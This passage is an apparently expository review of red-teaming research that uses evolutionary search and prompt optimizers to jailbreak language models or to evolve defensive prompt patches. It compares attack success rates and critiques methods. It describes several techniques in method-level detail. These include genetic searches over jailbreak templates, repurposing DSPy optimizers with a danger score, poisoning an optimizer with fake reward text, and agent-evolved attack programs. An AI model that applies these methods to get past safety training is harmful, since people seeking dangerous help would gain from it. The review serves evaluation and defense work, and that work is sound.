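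The search had a plain version, which recombined whole sentences, and a hierarchical version, which also searched over individual words. The main test used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the hierarchical version succeeded on 60.8% of requests, the plain version on 56.2%, GCG on 45.4% and the original handwritten jailbreak on 2.3%. On two weaker models, both versions exceeded 97%. When a language model rechecked whether those two models' replies answered the requests, the plain version scored slightly higher. The word-level search therefore seems to help mainly on harder targets.

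The starting text and the mutation method made more difference. With a basic genetic algorithm on Llama 2, starting from the handwritten jailbreak instead of a bland description of an assistant raised the ASR from 27.3% to 41.5%. Using a language model to mutate the prompts, instead of swapping in synonyms, added another 15 points. The starting prompt mattered more in this attack search than in Guo and colleagues' search for accurate task instructions, where they found it had only a slight effect.

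All of these models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. However, Liu and colleagues mention that the search did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt, and this limitation is still relevant to defenders.

### The same algorithm as a defense

In *Defensive Prompt Patch* (DPP), Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the hierarchical algorithm to evolve a "patch", a short instruction that the operator attaches to every user message.

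1. Write a prototype patch and have GPT-4 reword it several times to make a population.
2. Score every patch on one harmful request and one harmless request.
3. Search over words (the sentence level). Each word gets the average score of the patches that contain it, averaged again with its score from the previous round so that one lucky round counts for less. A word may then give way to a synonym, with better odds for synonyms that score well.
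4. Search over sentences (the paragraph level). Rescore the patches, pick parents by score, swap sentences between pairs of parents, and occasionally have GPT-4 rewrite an offspring.
5. After a set number of rounds, carry the population over to the next pair of requests. When the pairs run out, keep the best patch.

Suppose one patch is "Check the facts first. Be brief." and another is "Examine the facts first. Be polite." If patches with "check" tend to outscore patches with "examine", the sentence level will tend to put "check" into the second patch. The paragraph level can then move "Be polite" into the first. A search that only shuffles sentences can fix a bad word inside one only if a rewrite happens to change it. Liu and colleagues found that their plain version stopped improving while the hierarchical one kept improving.

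The score of a patch $d$ is

$$S(d)=\alpha\,\log P(\text{refusal}\mid \text{harmful request},d)+\beta\,\log P(\text{normal answer}\mid \text{harmless request},d).$$

The first term mirrors AutoDAN's fitness function, with a refusal in place of the words of agreement. The second term has no counterpart in the attack. Like the condition $G(d)\ge g$ in the defender's problem, it protects usefulness, but it doesn't set a minimum, so a large enough gain in refusals can outweigh any loss of usefulness. Xiong and colleagues made $\beta$ ten times $\alpha$ for Llama 2 7B Chat and did the reverse for Mistral 7B Instruct, which has weaker safety training.

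The training data consisted of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with a refusal written by Llama 2, and 100 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Xiong and colleagues write the first term for jailbreak prompts, but the data they describe are plain requests. Apparently, then, the search optimized for refusals in general and did not train on the attacks used in the tests.

### Static and adaptive results

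In the static tests, Xiong and colleagues generated attack prompts against each undefended model and then added the patch. In the adaptive tests, they ran each attack on the model with the patch already in place. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Llama 2, no patch | Llama 2, static | Llama 2, adaptive | Mistral, no patch | Mistral, static | Mistral, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
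| Base64 (encodes the request) | 99 | 1 | – | 99 | 0 | – |
| ICA (shows examples of compliance) | 69 | 0 | 16 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 64 | 10 | 11 | 97 | 3 | 47 |
| GCG | 55 | 4 | 12 | 99 | 2 | 39 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 10 | 4 | – | 100 | 4 | 84 |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 12 | 4 | – | 100 | 2 | 84 |
| Catastrophic (varies the sampling settings) | – | – | 25 | – | – | 28 |
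| Mean | 51.5 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 98.5 | 2.0 | 46.9 |

The means in the bottom row don't all cover the same attacks. Xiong and colleagues left Base64 out of the adaptive tests because it has nothing to optimize, and added Catastrophic. On Llama 2 they also dropped PAIR and TAP, which had barely worked on that model. Across only the attacks used in both tests, mean ASR rises from 4.7% to 13.0% on Llama 2 and from 2.4% to 50.7% on Mistral. These increases are slightly smaller than in the published means for Llama 2 and slightly larger for Mistral.

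The AutoDAN row comes closest to a fair comparison of attack and defense, since the same kind of genetic algorithm produced both the attack and the patch, and the attacker in the adaptive test went last, after seeing the patch. On Llama 2, seeing the patch raised the attacker's ASR only from 10% to 11%, still far below the 64% on the unpatched model. On Mistral, it raised the ASR from 3% to 47%, which undid nearly half of the defense's effect. Against PAIR and TAP, the Mistral patch kept only 16 points of protection. The algorithm therefore produced a fairly durable defense for Llama 2, which already refused well, and a much more fragile one for Mistral, which didn't.

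DPP still had the lowest mean ASR of any defense in the adaptive comparison. Self-Reminder, a handwritten reminder to behave responsibly, averaged 24.1% on Llama 2 and 79.6% on Mistral. Goal Prioritization, a long handwritten prompt with worked examples, averaged 34.6% and 62.7%.

The Mistral figures may be too low, however. Xiong and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases, and the list used for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP includes "I'm sorry". The evolved patch for Mistral tells the model to begin certain replies with those words. If the model apologized and then answered the harmful request, the test would count the reply as a refusal. A judge that read the whole reply would have shown how often this happened.

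### What the patches cost, and what they say

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Defensive Prompt Patch made Mistral less useful on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model. Mistral's win rate fell from 90.3% to 75.1% with the patch, compared with 56.6% with Goal Prioritization and 88.8% with Self-Reminder. The abstract of the final version, published in the Findings of ACL (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025), still described the impact on usefulness as "negligible", though a 15-point loss is hard to describe that way.

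On Llama 2, the win rate actually rose, from 81.4% to 83.0%, but this was the best of three runs from different prototypes:

| Llama 2 | Win rate | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 81.4 | 51.5 | – |
| Patch 1 (the headline result) | 83.0 | 3.8 | 15.9 |
| Patch 2 | 74.6 | 4.3 | 16.8 |
| Patch 3 | 70.7 | 2.5 | 23.9 |
| Self-Reminder | 64.8 | 6.3 | 24.1 |

Patch 2 lost 7 points of win rate and patch 3 lost 11. Patch 3's wording is close to Self-Reminder's, and both include an instruction to Llama 2 to avoid "harmful or misleading content". Patch 3 did better than Self-Reminder on static tests and on usefulness, but the two were practically equal under adaptive attack. If the search started from something like Self-Reminder, the optimization added almost no robustness to adaptive attacks.

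The patches are oddly worded. Patch 1 reads "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", which doesn't mention safety. The Mistral patch tells the model to start with an apology if the request "relates to defective components", which literally means faulty parts. Xiong and colleagues treat the Mistral patch as an explicit instruction to refuse and describe their patches as interpretable, citing the low perplexity of patch 1 (57, compared with 8,781 for a defense produced by gradient-based search). Low perplexity shows that a patch is fluent, but it doesn't explain why a sentence about defective components makes a model refuse to help with crimes.

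A plausible explanation is that the fitness function rewarded the probability of a refusal, and an order to apologize raises that probability directly. The condition attached to the order only had to be vague enough to spare most harmless requests. Synonym swaps could easily have turned a phrase about harmful content into one about faulty parts, and nothing in the search would have changed it back as long as the score did not drop. An operator who reviewed this text before deploying it would have good reason to worry that the model would refuse to help a customer with a broken dishwasher.

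Part of the protection came from the patch's position. For Llama 2, Xiong and colleagues evolved three patches to go before the user's message and three to go after it. Under adaptive GCG attack, the ASR averaged 57% (54% to 59%) for the patches before the message and 15% (12% to 19%) for those after it. GCG's static ASR without any patch was 55%, so the patches in front gave essentially no protection once the attacker could optimize against them. This gives some support to the suggestion, in the slides on Wolf and colleagues' theorem, that operators should add a prompt after the user's text, at least against an attacker with a limited budget.

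### General optimizers with a danger score

Xiong and colleagues had to modify an attack to get a defense. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) started from optimizers that people use every day to make prompts more accurate, and changed only the reward. They took three from the popular toolkit DSPy: GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA. Only GEPA is an evolutionary search; SIMBA refines a prompt over small batches of examples.

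A judge model, GPT-5.1, read each harmful request and the target's answer and returned a danger score between 0 (a clear refusal) and 1 (detailed, usable help with something harmful). Each optimizer then looked for the system prompt

$$s^*=\arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(x,M(s,x))\big],$$

where $M(s,x)$ is the target model's answer to request $x$ under system prompt $s$, and $J$ is the judge's score. This is the attacker's problem from the previous section with a graded score instead of a yes or no, and with the system prompt as the text that evolves. The searches used 150 requests from two public collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. The mean danger scores were:

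| Optimizer | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a one-line starting prompt) | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.645 | 0.046 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.746 | 0.581 | 0.704 | 0.103 |
| GEPA | 0.477 | 0.469 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| SIMBA | 0.792 | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.347 |

All twelve searches raised the score. The effect was largest on Qwen, a small open model, and the absolute gains were smallest on Gemini, whose score was already high under the starting prompt. Claude's score rose more than sevenfold under SIMBA, though from a very low base. These optimizers have no components designed for jailbreaking, so the result is good evidence that an attacker can make considerable progress with off-the-shelf tools and a different fitness function.

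SIMBA did best on every model, as Shamsi and colleagues state. They rank GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA by a wide margin on Qwen and a smaller one on Llama 4, so their order depends on the model. GEPA also ran with a lighter preset than MIPROv2, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more dangerous.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck. Shamsi and colleagues average the scores over what they call an evaluation set, but they do not say that its requests were separate from the 150 that guided the search. If the requests were the same, the rule of thumb from Giummarra and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how large a gain luck could produce. Suppose that a search tried 20 candidates and that the difference between two prompts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 across requests (both numbers are invented). The winner would then appear to gain about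 0.08 by luck alone, which is more than MIPROv2 gained on Claude or Gemini (just under 0.06 on each). A gain of 0.70 on Qwen is far too large to be luck, although it might be smaller on new requests.

The judge, GPT-5.1, is another weak point. It both guided the search and graded the results, so its errors could have inflated the reported scores. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen traces by hand and agreed with the judge's scores. Even with perfect agreement, a sample of 25 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%.

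A mean danger score also differs from an ASR because it doesn't show how many answers were dangerous. Claude's 0.347 could mean that about a third of its answers were fully dangerous and the rest harmless, or that nearly all of them fell in the range the judge's instructions call "mixed / borderline". Those are very different outcomes for a company deciding whether its safety training held.

My biggest reservation would be about who could carry out this attack.

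Shamsi and colleagues motivate the work with attackers who keep rewording their requests until one gets through, but their search rewrites the system prompt and leaves the harmful requests unchanged. A chatbot user can't edit the system prompt, but a developer who builds on a company's model usually can, and so can anyone who runs an open model. The results therefore describe the risk from malicious operators better than the risk from malicious users.

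They also ran the optimizers in only one direction. Minimizing the score instead of maximizing it would give a defense search with the same tools and the same judge, and comparing the two sets of results would directly test whether the two directions are symmetric. The defense search would also need harmless requests and a second score to guard against over-refusal.

### Beam search in both directions

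An optimizer doesn't have to be evolutionary to serve both sides. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, used beam search, which builds a text piece by piece and keeps only the best-scoring versions at each step. It has no crossover. Their attack, JUMP, looks for a set of prompts $Q$ that together cover many harmful requests:

$$\min_{Q}\ \sum_{x}\ \min_{q\in Q} L(x,q),$$

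where the loss $L(x,q)$ is low if prompt $q$ makes the model likely to begin its answer to request $x$ with words of agreement. Because of the inner minimum, a prompt is valuable if it works on requests where the others fail, much as in GEPA's Pareto selection.

With ten tries per request, the strongest version of JUMP had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% on Vicuna 7B, 94% on Mistral 7B, 64% on Llama 3 8B and 50% on Llama 2 7B. None of these requests were used in the search, and Llama Guard, a classifier that labels unsafe replies, judged success.

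The defensive version, DUMP, optimizes a set of defense prompts against jailbreaks that AutoDAN produced. Hsu and colleagues tested it on two models, again with unseen requests and Llama Guard as the judge:

| Defense against AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 86% | 92% |
| DUMP | 72% | 80% |

DUMP stopped a bit more than a fifth of AutoDAN's successes on Vicuna and about an eighth on Mistral. That is modest compared with what the same kind of search achieved as an attack, and even this protection may have made the models less useful, since Hsu and colleagues report no measure of usefulness with these results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defense, because both models were very easy to jailbreak. JUMP's lower ASRs on the Llama models suggest that a defense would have had more existing resistance to build on there, as DPP did.

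Hsu and colleagues also show that attackers can have a second condition to meet, natural wording, because JUMP's unrestricted prompts looked unnatural enough for a perplexity filter to flag. When the search had to favor more natural wording, its ASR within ten tries fell by more than ten points on both Llama models. Starting from handwritten jailbreak templates recovered most of the loss. In a further comparison, all three attack methods, including AutoDAN, tended to do best when they started from templates that Hsu and colleagues had written. The success of these automatic attacks therefore depends partly on human-written templates, just as DPP's results depended on the prototype.

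### An ordinary optimizer with poisoned feedback

In all of these experiments, the people running the search chose its goal. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied an operator who runs a prompt optimizer for an innocent purpose while an outsider tampers with its inputs. This could happen if a company improves its system prompt using customer conversations that its staff can't read for privacy reasons, or using scores from another company's service.

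Most of the experiments used TextGrad, an optimizer in which a language model reads a batch of requests, answers, and scores, then revises the system prompt. It revises one prompt at a time, with no population, so it isn't evolutionary. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and wrote the revisions, starting from a generic helpful-assistant prompt. The optimizer's stated goal was always helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 others.

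| What the optimizer received | ASR at the start | Highest ASR during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, genuine helpfulness scores | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, genuine correctness scores | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, harm scores passed off as helpfulness scores | 7% | 54% |
| The same, with a different optimizer (Trace) | 8% | 53% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4.1 | 1% | 24% |
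| Harmful requests with fake scores written into them, genuine helpfulness scores | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with genuine correctness scores | 8% | 56% |
| Mostly harmless requests, 10% from HarmBench, with fake scores | 8% | 18% |

In the first row, an outsider whose only action was to fill the training data with harmful requests surprisingly made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, GPT-4.1 responded to the harmful requests by writing safety rules into the prompt, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. The search is therefore not fully symmetric between harm and safety. Swapping synonyms makes neither safe nor unsafe prompts more likely, but a language model that writes the revisions has had safety training and may favor safe ones.

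The scores could overcome that tendency. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness scores with harm scores, the ASR rose by as much as 48 percentage points, even though they still instructed the optimizer to aim for helpfulness. The optimizer inferred the actual objective from the scores and wrote system prompts that told the model to disregard its safety rules. GPT-5.1 was much safer at the start, and its final ASR was less than half of GPT-4.1's, but it was still vulnerable.

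An attacker who can't change the scores can imitate them. In the fake reward attack, the attacker adds text resembling the optimizer's feedback to each request, with high scores for the requests most likely to produce harmful answers. The optimizer mistakes this text for a real score. The attack raised the ASR to 30%, and to 56% when the real scores measured correctness, slightly higher than when the attacker controlled the scores. It was weaker when only a tenth of the requests came from HarmBench, but it still more than doubled the ASR.

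Zhao and colleagues propose a simple defense called highlighting, which clearly marks where each request begins and ends so that the optimizer can recognize fake feedback as part of the request. In the main fake reward experiment, this cut the highest ASR from 30% to 15%, and the increase over the starting ASR from 23 points to 7. The average helpfulness score also returned to its level without the attack. This test used the original attack, however, and an attacker who knew about the markers could try to imitate them too. Highlighting also can't help when the genuine scores are corrupt. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, which they leave to future work.

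Each configuration ran only once, and the table reports the worst value from each run's 50 steps, which may not come from the prompt an operator would have deployed. Taking the maximum would normally exaggerate an increase, but the exaggeration appears small here, since even the maximum in the first row stayed below that run's starting value.

An evolutionary optimizer might respond differently to fake feedback than to corrupt scores. GEPA also has a language model read requests and scores together, so fake feedback could plausibly mislead its revisions too. But each revision must still pass GEPA's test, so with genuine scores, a harmful revision would survive only if it happened to do well on the operator's own metric. With corrupt scores, the same test would lead GEPA to keep the harmful revisions and discard the safe ones.

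## Experiments that evolve attacks

An attack search can reach a high ASR for reasons that have little to do with evolution. Much of AutoDAN's success on Llama 2, for instance, came from its handwritten starting prompt and the language model that reworded it. Dong and colleagues see the same problem across evolutionary attacks. Studies often change the form of the candidates, the fitness function, the feedback and the query budget together, so their results rarely show how much the evolutionary algorithm contributed. Some experiments do change one thing at a time, and a few compare evolution with another search with the same budget.

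### What researchers have evolved

The first searches evolved a single text. *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) used a standard genetic algorithm to look for one that would work across many requests. The algorithm used only the target model's raw output, not its gradients or other internals.

In Rainbow Teaming (2024), Samvelyan and colleagues instead used the MAP-Elites grid to evolve a varied set of prompts. According to Dong and colleagues, fine-tuning the target model on these prompts made it more resistant to attacks it had not seen.

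*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete systems for red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a model for failures. A designer model, GPT-5, reads an archive of earlier systems with their scores and writes several new ones as code. Each new system attacks the target on a small set of requests, and only the best one goes through a full test and joins the archive.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 47 published jailbreak methods, rewritten as programs with a common interface. A coding agent revised single programs, combined pairs, or wrote new ones. A program the agent produced stayed only if it outscored a reference, such as its parent.

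### Success rates on commercial models

| System | Target | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | GPT-5.1 | 100 |
| AgenticRed | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 |
| AgenticRed | Qwen3-Max | 96 |
| AgenticRed | GPT-5.2 | 88 |
| AgenticRed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 |
| AgenticRed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 |
| RedDarwin | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 |
| RedDarwin | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 |
| RedDarwin | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 |

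The two sets of rates aren't comparable. Yuan and colleagues evolved their systems against small open models, then ran them on the commercial ones without retuning. They took their requests from HarmBench and judged the answers with its classifier, and they give no query counts with the rates. (Their text puts Claude Haiku 4.5 at 44%, not 48%.) When five people checked 200 answers, the classifier agreed with the majority on 88.5% of them, but of the answers the majority considered failures, it counted a quarter as successes.

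Ma and colleagues gave a coding agent the full set of programs and at most ten queries to the target per request. They tested it on 50 requests not used in the search. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to every request within four queries, though a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the four models used to develop the programs.

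The limit of ten queries applies only to the final test. Developing the programs meant scoring 72 candidates on 50 requests against each of four models, or at least 14,400 attack runs, many with several queries each. Someone who obtains the finished programs needs only the ten queries.

In the published results, the 11 evolved programs in the transfer test had a mean ASR of about 92% on the development requests, 85% on new requests with the same four models, and 65% on new requests with three new models. The search therefore overfitted to the models more than to the requests. One program averaged 96.5% in development but only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another averaged 78% in development and reached 84% on that model, the highest of any program. An attacker who kept only the top scorer from development would have discarded the program that worked best on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

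Ma and colleagues ran the agent Kimi-Code on 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, with ten queries per request. It succeeded on 25% of requests with no programs, 50% with the original 47, and 75% with both the original and evolved programs. The gain from adding the evolved programs amounts to five requests, which could be chance. The full rise from 25% to 75% is much harder to attribute to chance, but half of it came from the original programs, a library of methods that people had already published.

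### The starting material

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes six experiments that differ only in what the search starts from. A genetic program assembles attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct from a pool of text fragments. When a fragment repeatedly scores well, the program adds it to the pool as a new building block. The search added 40 fragments and covered 53.3% of one category of attack when it started from a curated pool of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it added none when it started from a random pool of the same size.

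These figures count promoted fragments, not harmful answers, so they can't be converted into an attack success rate. But both runs used the same algorithm, and one produced no fragments to build on.

AgenticRed depended on its starting point too. Its archive began with two systems. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one and repeated the search, the results stopped improving after the second generation. The search also fell well short of its best results when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer.

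Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, a paper for the CODASPY 2026 security conference, compared two kinds of evolutionary search. Their genetic algorithm used crossover and mutation, while their evolution strategy used mutation alone. Both changed individual words without help from a language model, began with handwritten jailbreak templates, and stopped after eight generations or at the first answer without a stock refusal phrase. The ASRs, in percent:

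| Target | Plain request | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no system prompt | 65.3 | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, default system prompt | 0.9 | 23.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no system prompt | 72.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, default system prompt | 13.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, default system prompt | 19.9 | 100 | 100 |

The plain requests are a weak baseline, because the searches began from prompts that already contained jailbreak templates. On the weaker models, most successes came in the first few generations, which Sun and Karafili take as a sign that the starting prompts were strong. A better control would send fresh starting prompts for the same number of queries. The evolution strategy's small lead is also hard to interpret, because its population was 40% larger, so the same cap on generations allowed it more queries.

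The Llama 2 rows may be the most useful part of the table for defenders. The default system prompt cut the genetic algorithm's ASR from 82.1% to 23.5%, even though the search ran with that prompt in place.

Sun and Karafili then compared their two searches, which see only the target's output, with AutoDAN, which can also read the target's word probabilities. They turned off AutoDAN's language-model mutation to make the comparison fairer. All the methods reached at least 98.7% on Vicuna. On Llama 2, the plain version of AutoDAN reached 37.9% and the hierarchical version 61.3%, compared with 23.5% and 30.3% for Sun and Karafili's searches. This suggests that access to word probabilities helps mostly on harder targets. However, the rates and running times for their own searches are identical to those from the main experiment, which used a different list of requests, so the comparison may mix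 two test sets.

### Transfer and the choice of prompts

Sun and Karafili also sent their successful prompts, unchanged, to OpenAI models that the search had never queried. Prompts that the genetic algorithm evolved on Llama 2 got past GPT-5's refusals 83.7% of the time, compared with only 25.4% for those evolved on Vicuna. They conclude that attacks evolved on better-defended models generalize better.

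A simpler explanation is that the test included only prompts that had worked on the source model. Those prompts covered all of the requests on Vicuna but only 23.5% on Llama 2, probably the milder ones. Assuming one prompt per request, the Vicuna prompts succeeded on more of the full list. They got past GPT-5 on about 25% of requests, compared with about 20% (0.235 × 0.837) for the Llama 2 prompts. On GPT-4.1, the figures were about 66% and 23%. A fair test of which prompts transfer better would use only the requests that both source models had answered.

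### Crossover and mutation

Evidence on the two operators is somewhat better, because several groups removed one and kept the other.

- *REPRO* (2026) describes an attack search with a learned rule for choosing strategies. On 50 requests, removing crossover lowered the ASR by 10 points on GPT-4o-mini (95% interval 2 to 18) and by 8 points on Llama 3.3 70B (2 to 16). Choosing strategies at random lowered it by 12 and 8 points. These drops amount to four to six requests.
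- *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) held the number of new prompts per round constant, with five runs of each version on GPT-4o-mini. Crossover and mutation together reduced refusals fastest, and crossover alone was slowest.

Both results support using the two operators together. They don't show how much either adds in general, since Sun and Karafili's evolution strategy did well without crossover, and GEPA had mixed results with crossover on ordinary tasks.

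Crossover might help by supplying text that a language model wouldn't write by itself. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) tested how varied a language model's mutations are by asking it to mutate a computer program 300 times in a row. Across 150 such chains, with 50 different instructions, the median chain passed through only about ten distinct program structures. Classical random mutation produced far fewer repeats.

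AgenticRed showed a similar pattern at the level of whole systems. In one run of ten generations, every generation's system used attack templates and contained its own mutation and crossover. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the red-teaming research in the designer model's training data. The designer kept reusing published ideas, which limited the search's ability to find unfamiliar kinds of failure.

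### Keeping separate groups of prompts

One remedy for this sameness is to divide the population. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, grouped prompts into "species" by the similarity of the prompts and the responses they produced. These groups formed during the search, whereas in MAP-Elites the designer lays out the grid beforehand. Each species had a limited size, and the search stopped breeding from any that no longer improved. Their fitness function rewarded toxic language, as scored by Google's Perspective API, rather than dangerous instructions.

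Over five runs on Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity peaked at 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and using species also produced prompts that covered more topics. The higher peak came from a small number of extreme prompts, since the 95th percentile was nearly the same (0.30 with species, 0.31 without). It could also depend on a single lucky run.

The gain in peak toxicity largely disappeared in a second study, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026). It gave each method about 1,000 evaluations and seven runs, and added RainbowPlus, a search with a fixed grid of risk categories and attack styles. All three methods reached comparable peaks, but the search with species climbed more slowly. Which of the two searches was more diverse depends on the measure, because RainbowPlus's best prompts were further apart on average, but those from the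 search with species formed more distinct clusters.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, then raised the budget to 2,000 evaluations and ten runs for each version. They tested each combination of two similarity measures and two methods of forming species. Neither method had a reliable advantage in toxicity, and the best prompts became less diverse in every version. In the version with the highest median toxicity, most high-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting topics. Versions with more species didn't reliably produce more varied attacks.

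The first study's conclusion that separate groups widen the range of failures found now looks too optimistic. The groups do change which prompts survive, but it is still unclear whether they help a tester find more kinds of failure, and we can't determine that by counting species.

### Evolution and simpler searches at equal cost

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) reports one of the strongest results in favor of evolutionary search. With a budget of 50 tests, its search for toxic responses beat the chosen baselines with an effect size above 0.9, meaning that a random result from the evolutionary method beats a random baseline result more than 90% of the time. Toxicity rose faster when an uncensored model wrote the prompts.

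*Learning to Inject* (2026) compared evolutionary search with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on prompt injection. Both methods used the same attack-writing model, the same scoring model, and 260 queries each. The evolutionary search was competitive on two small open models, but on GPT-5-nano it succeeded in 13.9% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the trained attacker. The evolutionary search was a reimplementation of the one by Nasr and colleagues, who had used a much stronger model for mutation and 800 queries. The comparison therefore covers only a small attack-writing model and a small query budget, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

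Budgets often differ by far more than that. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search used a median of 720 evaluations per request and a language-model attacker used 24. The paper sensibly treats the smaller budget as the first explanation to consider where the language-model attacker does worse, and rules it out as the reason where that attacker does better.

Search methods that generate the same number of candidates may not use the same number of tokens either. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five harmless tasks, in which a model writes programs to solve problems in computing and geometry. It compares these runs with independent sampling, where the model writes each program from the task description alone. Evolving a candidate took 5.7 times as many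 tokens on average, because the model also had to read the current program and part of the archive.

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution's lead over sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task, including one where it was slightly behind. In the other three, all on a single geometry problem, it led by 23% to 28%. These margins are probably a little low, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and sampling had mostly leveled off. Many small improvements to a good solution seem to have helped on the geometry problem, while on the other four tasks a fresh attempt was nearly as good as refining an existing solution.

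The largest apparent lead for evolution over sampling came from a scoring error. One evolved program was scored as beating sampling fivefold at scheduling transactions, even though it had scheduled only 3 of 300. After Oved and colleagues checked the programs, the lead shrank to 2%.

Comparing systems at a single budget can mislead, even when they all get the same budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and length of independent runs. On one task, one system ranked last with one run and first with forty.

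It isn't obvious how far these findings apply to jailbreaks. Repeated sampling could do about as well as evolution if a refusal gives the search little to improve on, but evolution should have more of an advantage if partial answers help the search find fuller ones. Which resource to count when comparing methods also depends on the attacker. Someone who risks losing an account after a few suspicious requests would count queries to the target, and may not mind using extra tokens on a separate model that writes the prompts. Someone attacking an open model on their own computers would care about total computation.

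*OptAgent* (2025), which used evolution for the harmless task of rewriting shoppers' search queries, also leaves the question open. Its score fell by 6.4% when the best of five independent rewrites replaced the evolutionary search. Unless the evolutionary search was also limited to five rewrites, some of that difference came from extra attempts.

Evolutionary search can improve on good starting prompts, and combining crossover with mutation seems to help. Few experiments show a large advantage over a simpler search with the same resources, and its size varies a lot with the task.

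### Finding a failure and finding none

A prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a model shows the developer a real failure, even if it's unclear how much evolution helped the attacker find it.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the attacker searches specifically for prompts that cause failures. RedDarwin's 100% on GPT-5.6 Sol means that the agent found a working attack for each of 50 chosen requests. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary conversations, a tester would need a sample of prompts from actual use.

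A search that finds no successful attacks is even harder to interpret. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites over combinations of attack strategies on four models, with 30 generations of 30 prompts for most of them. The search found high-scoring attacks on three models, but no attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer.

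Mitra doesn't claim that the model is safe against a larger search, and notes that the fitness function gave so many different answers the same score that selection had almost no basis for choosing between them. A more sensitive judge might have given higher scores to the answers that came closest to complying, so the search could build on them. The request was also a generic placeholder that named no particular harm, so there was little for a model to comply with.

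AgenticRed reached 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with specific harmful requests, a different judge and a system evolved on other models.

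## Experiments that evolve safety instructions

People usually run a prompt optimizer to get better answers, and their starting prompt often already contains safety rules. If the fitness function counts only correct answers, nothing in the search protects those rules.

### When only task success counts

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this problem with an agent that completes tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Venmo. The agent has notes with login details, and in some tasks the note for the app it needs holds another user's working credentials. Using them counts as harm, which a program detects automatically. The starting text had four overlapping safeguards:

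- Each note names its owner.
- The agent may use noted credentials only if they match the requester's own.
- After logging in, it must check that the account belongs to the requester.
- It must never act on another person's account.

Three GEPA searches each used 800 scored runs and rewarded only task success. GEPA could edit the heading of the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules, and an initially empty list of tips. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and wrote the revisions.

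GEPA produced 45 rewrites of the credential rules and kept 7 in its pool, close to its overall rate for edits (33 of 181). A judge model flagged 17 of the 45 as weakening a safeguard. So and colleagues read those 17 and found that 13 were stricter than the original. The old rule allowed credentials from the notes if they matched the requester's own, while the new versions told the agent to use only credentials from the app that stores the requester's passwords. The judge flagged these versions because they no longer included the matching check. Of the other four, two relaxed the check after login, one only saved the result of a check for reuse, and one was a false alarm. GEPA kept three of the stricter rules and none of these four.

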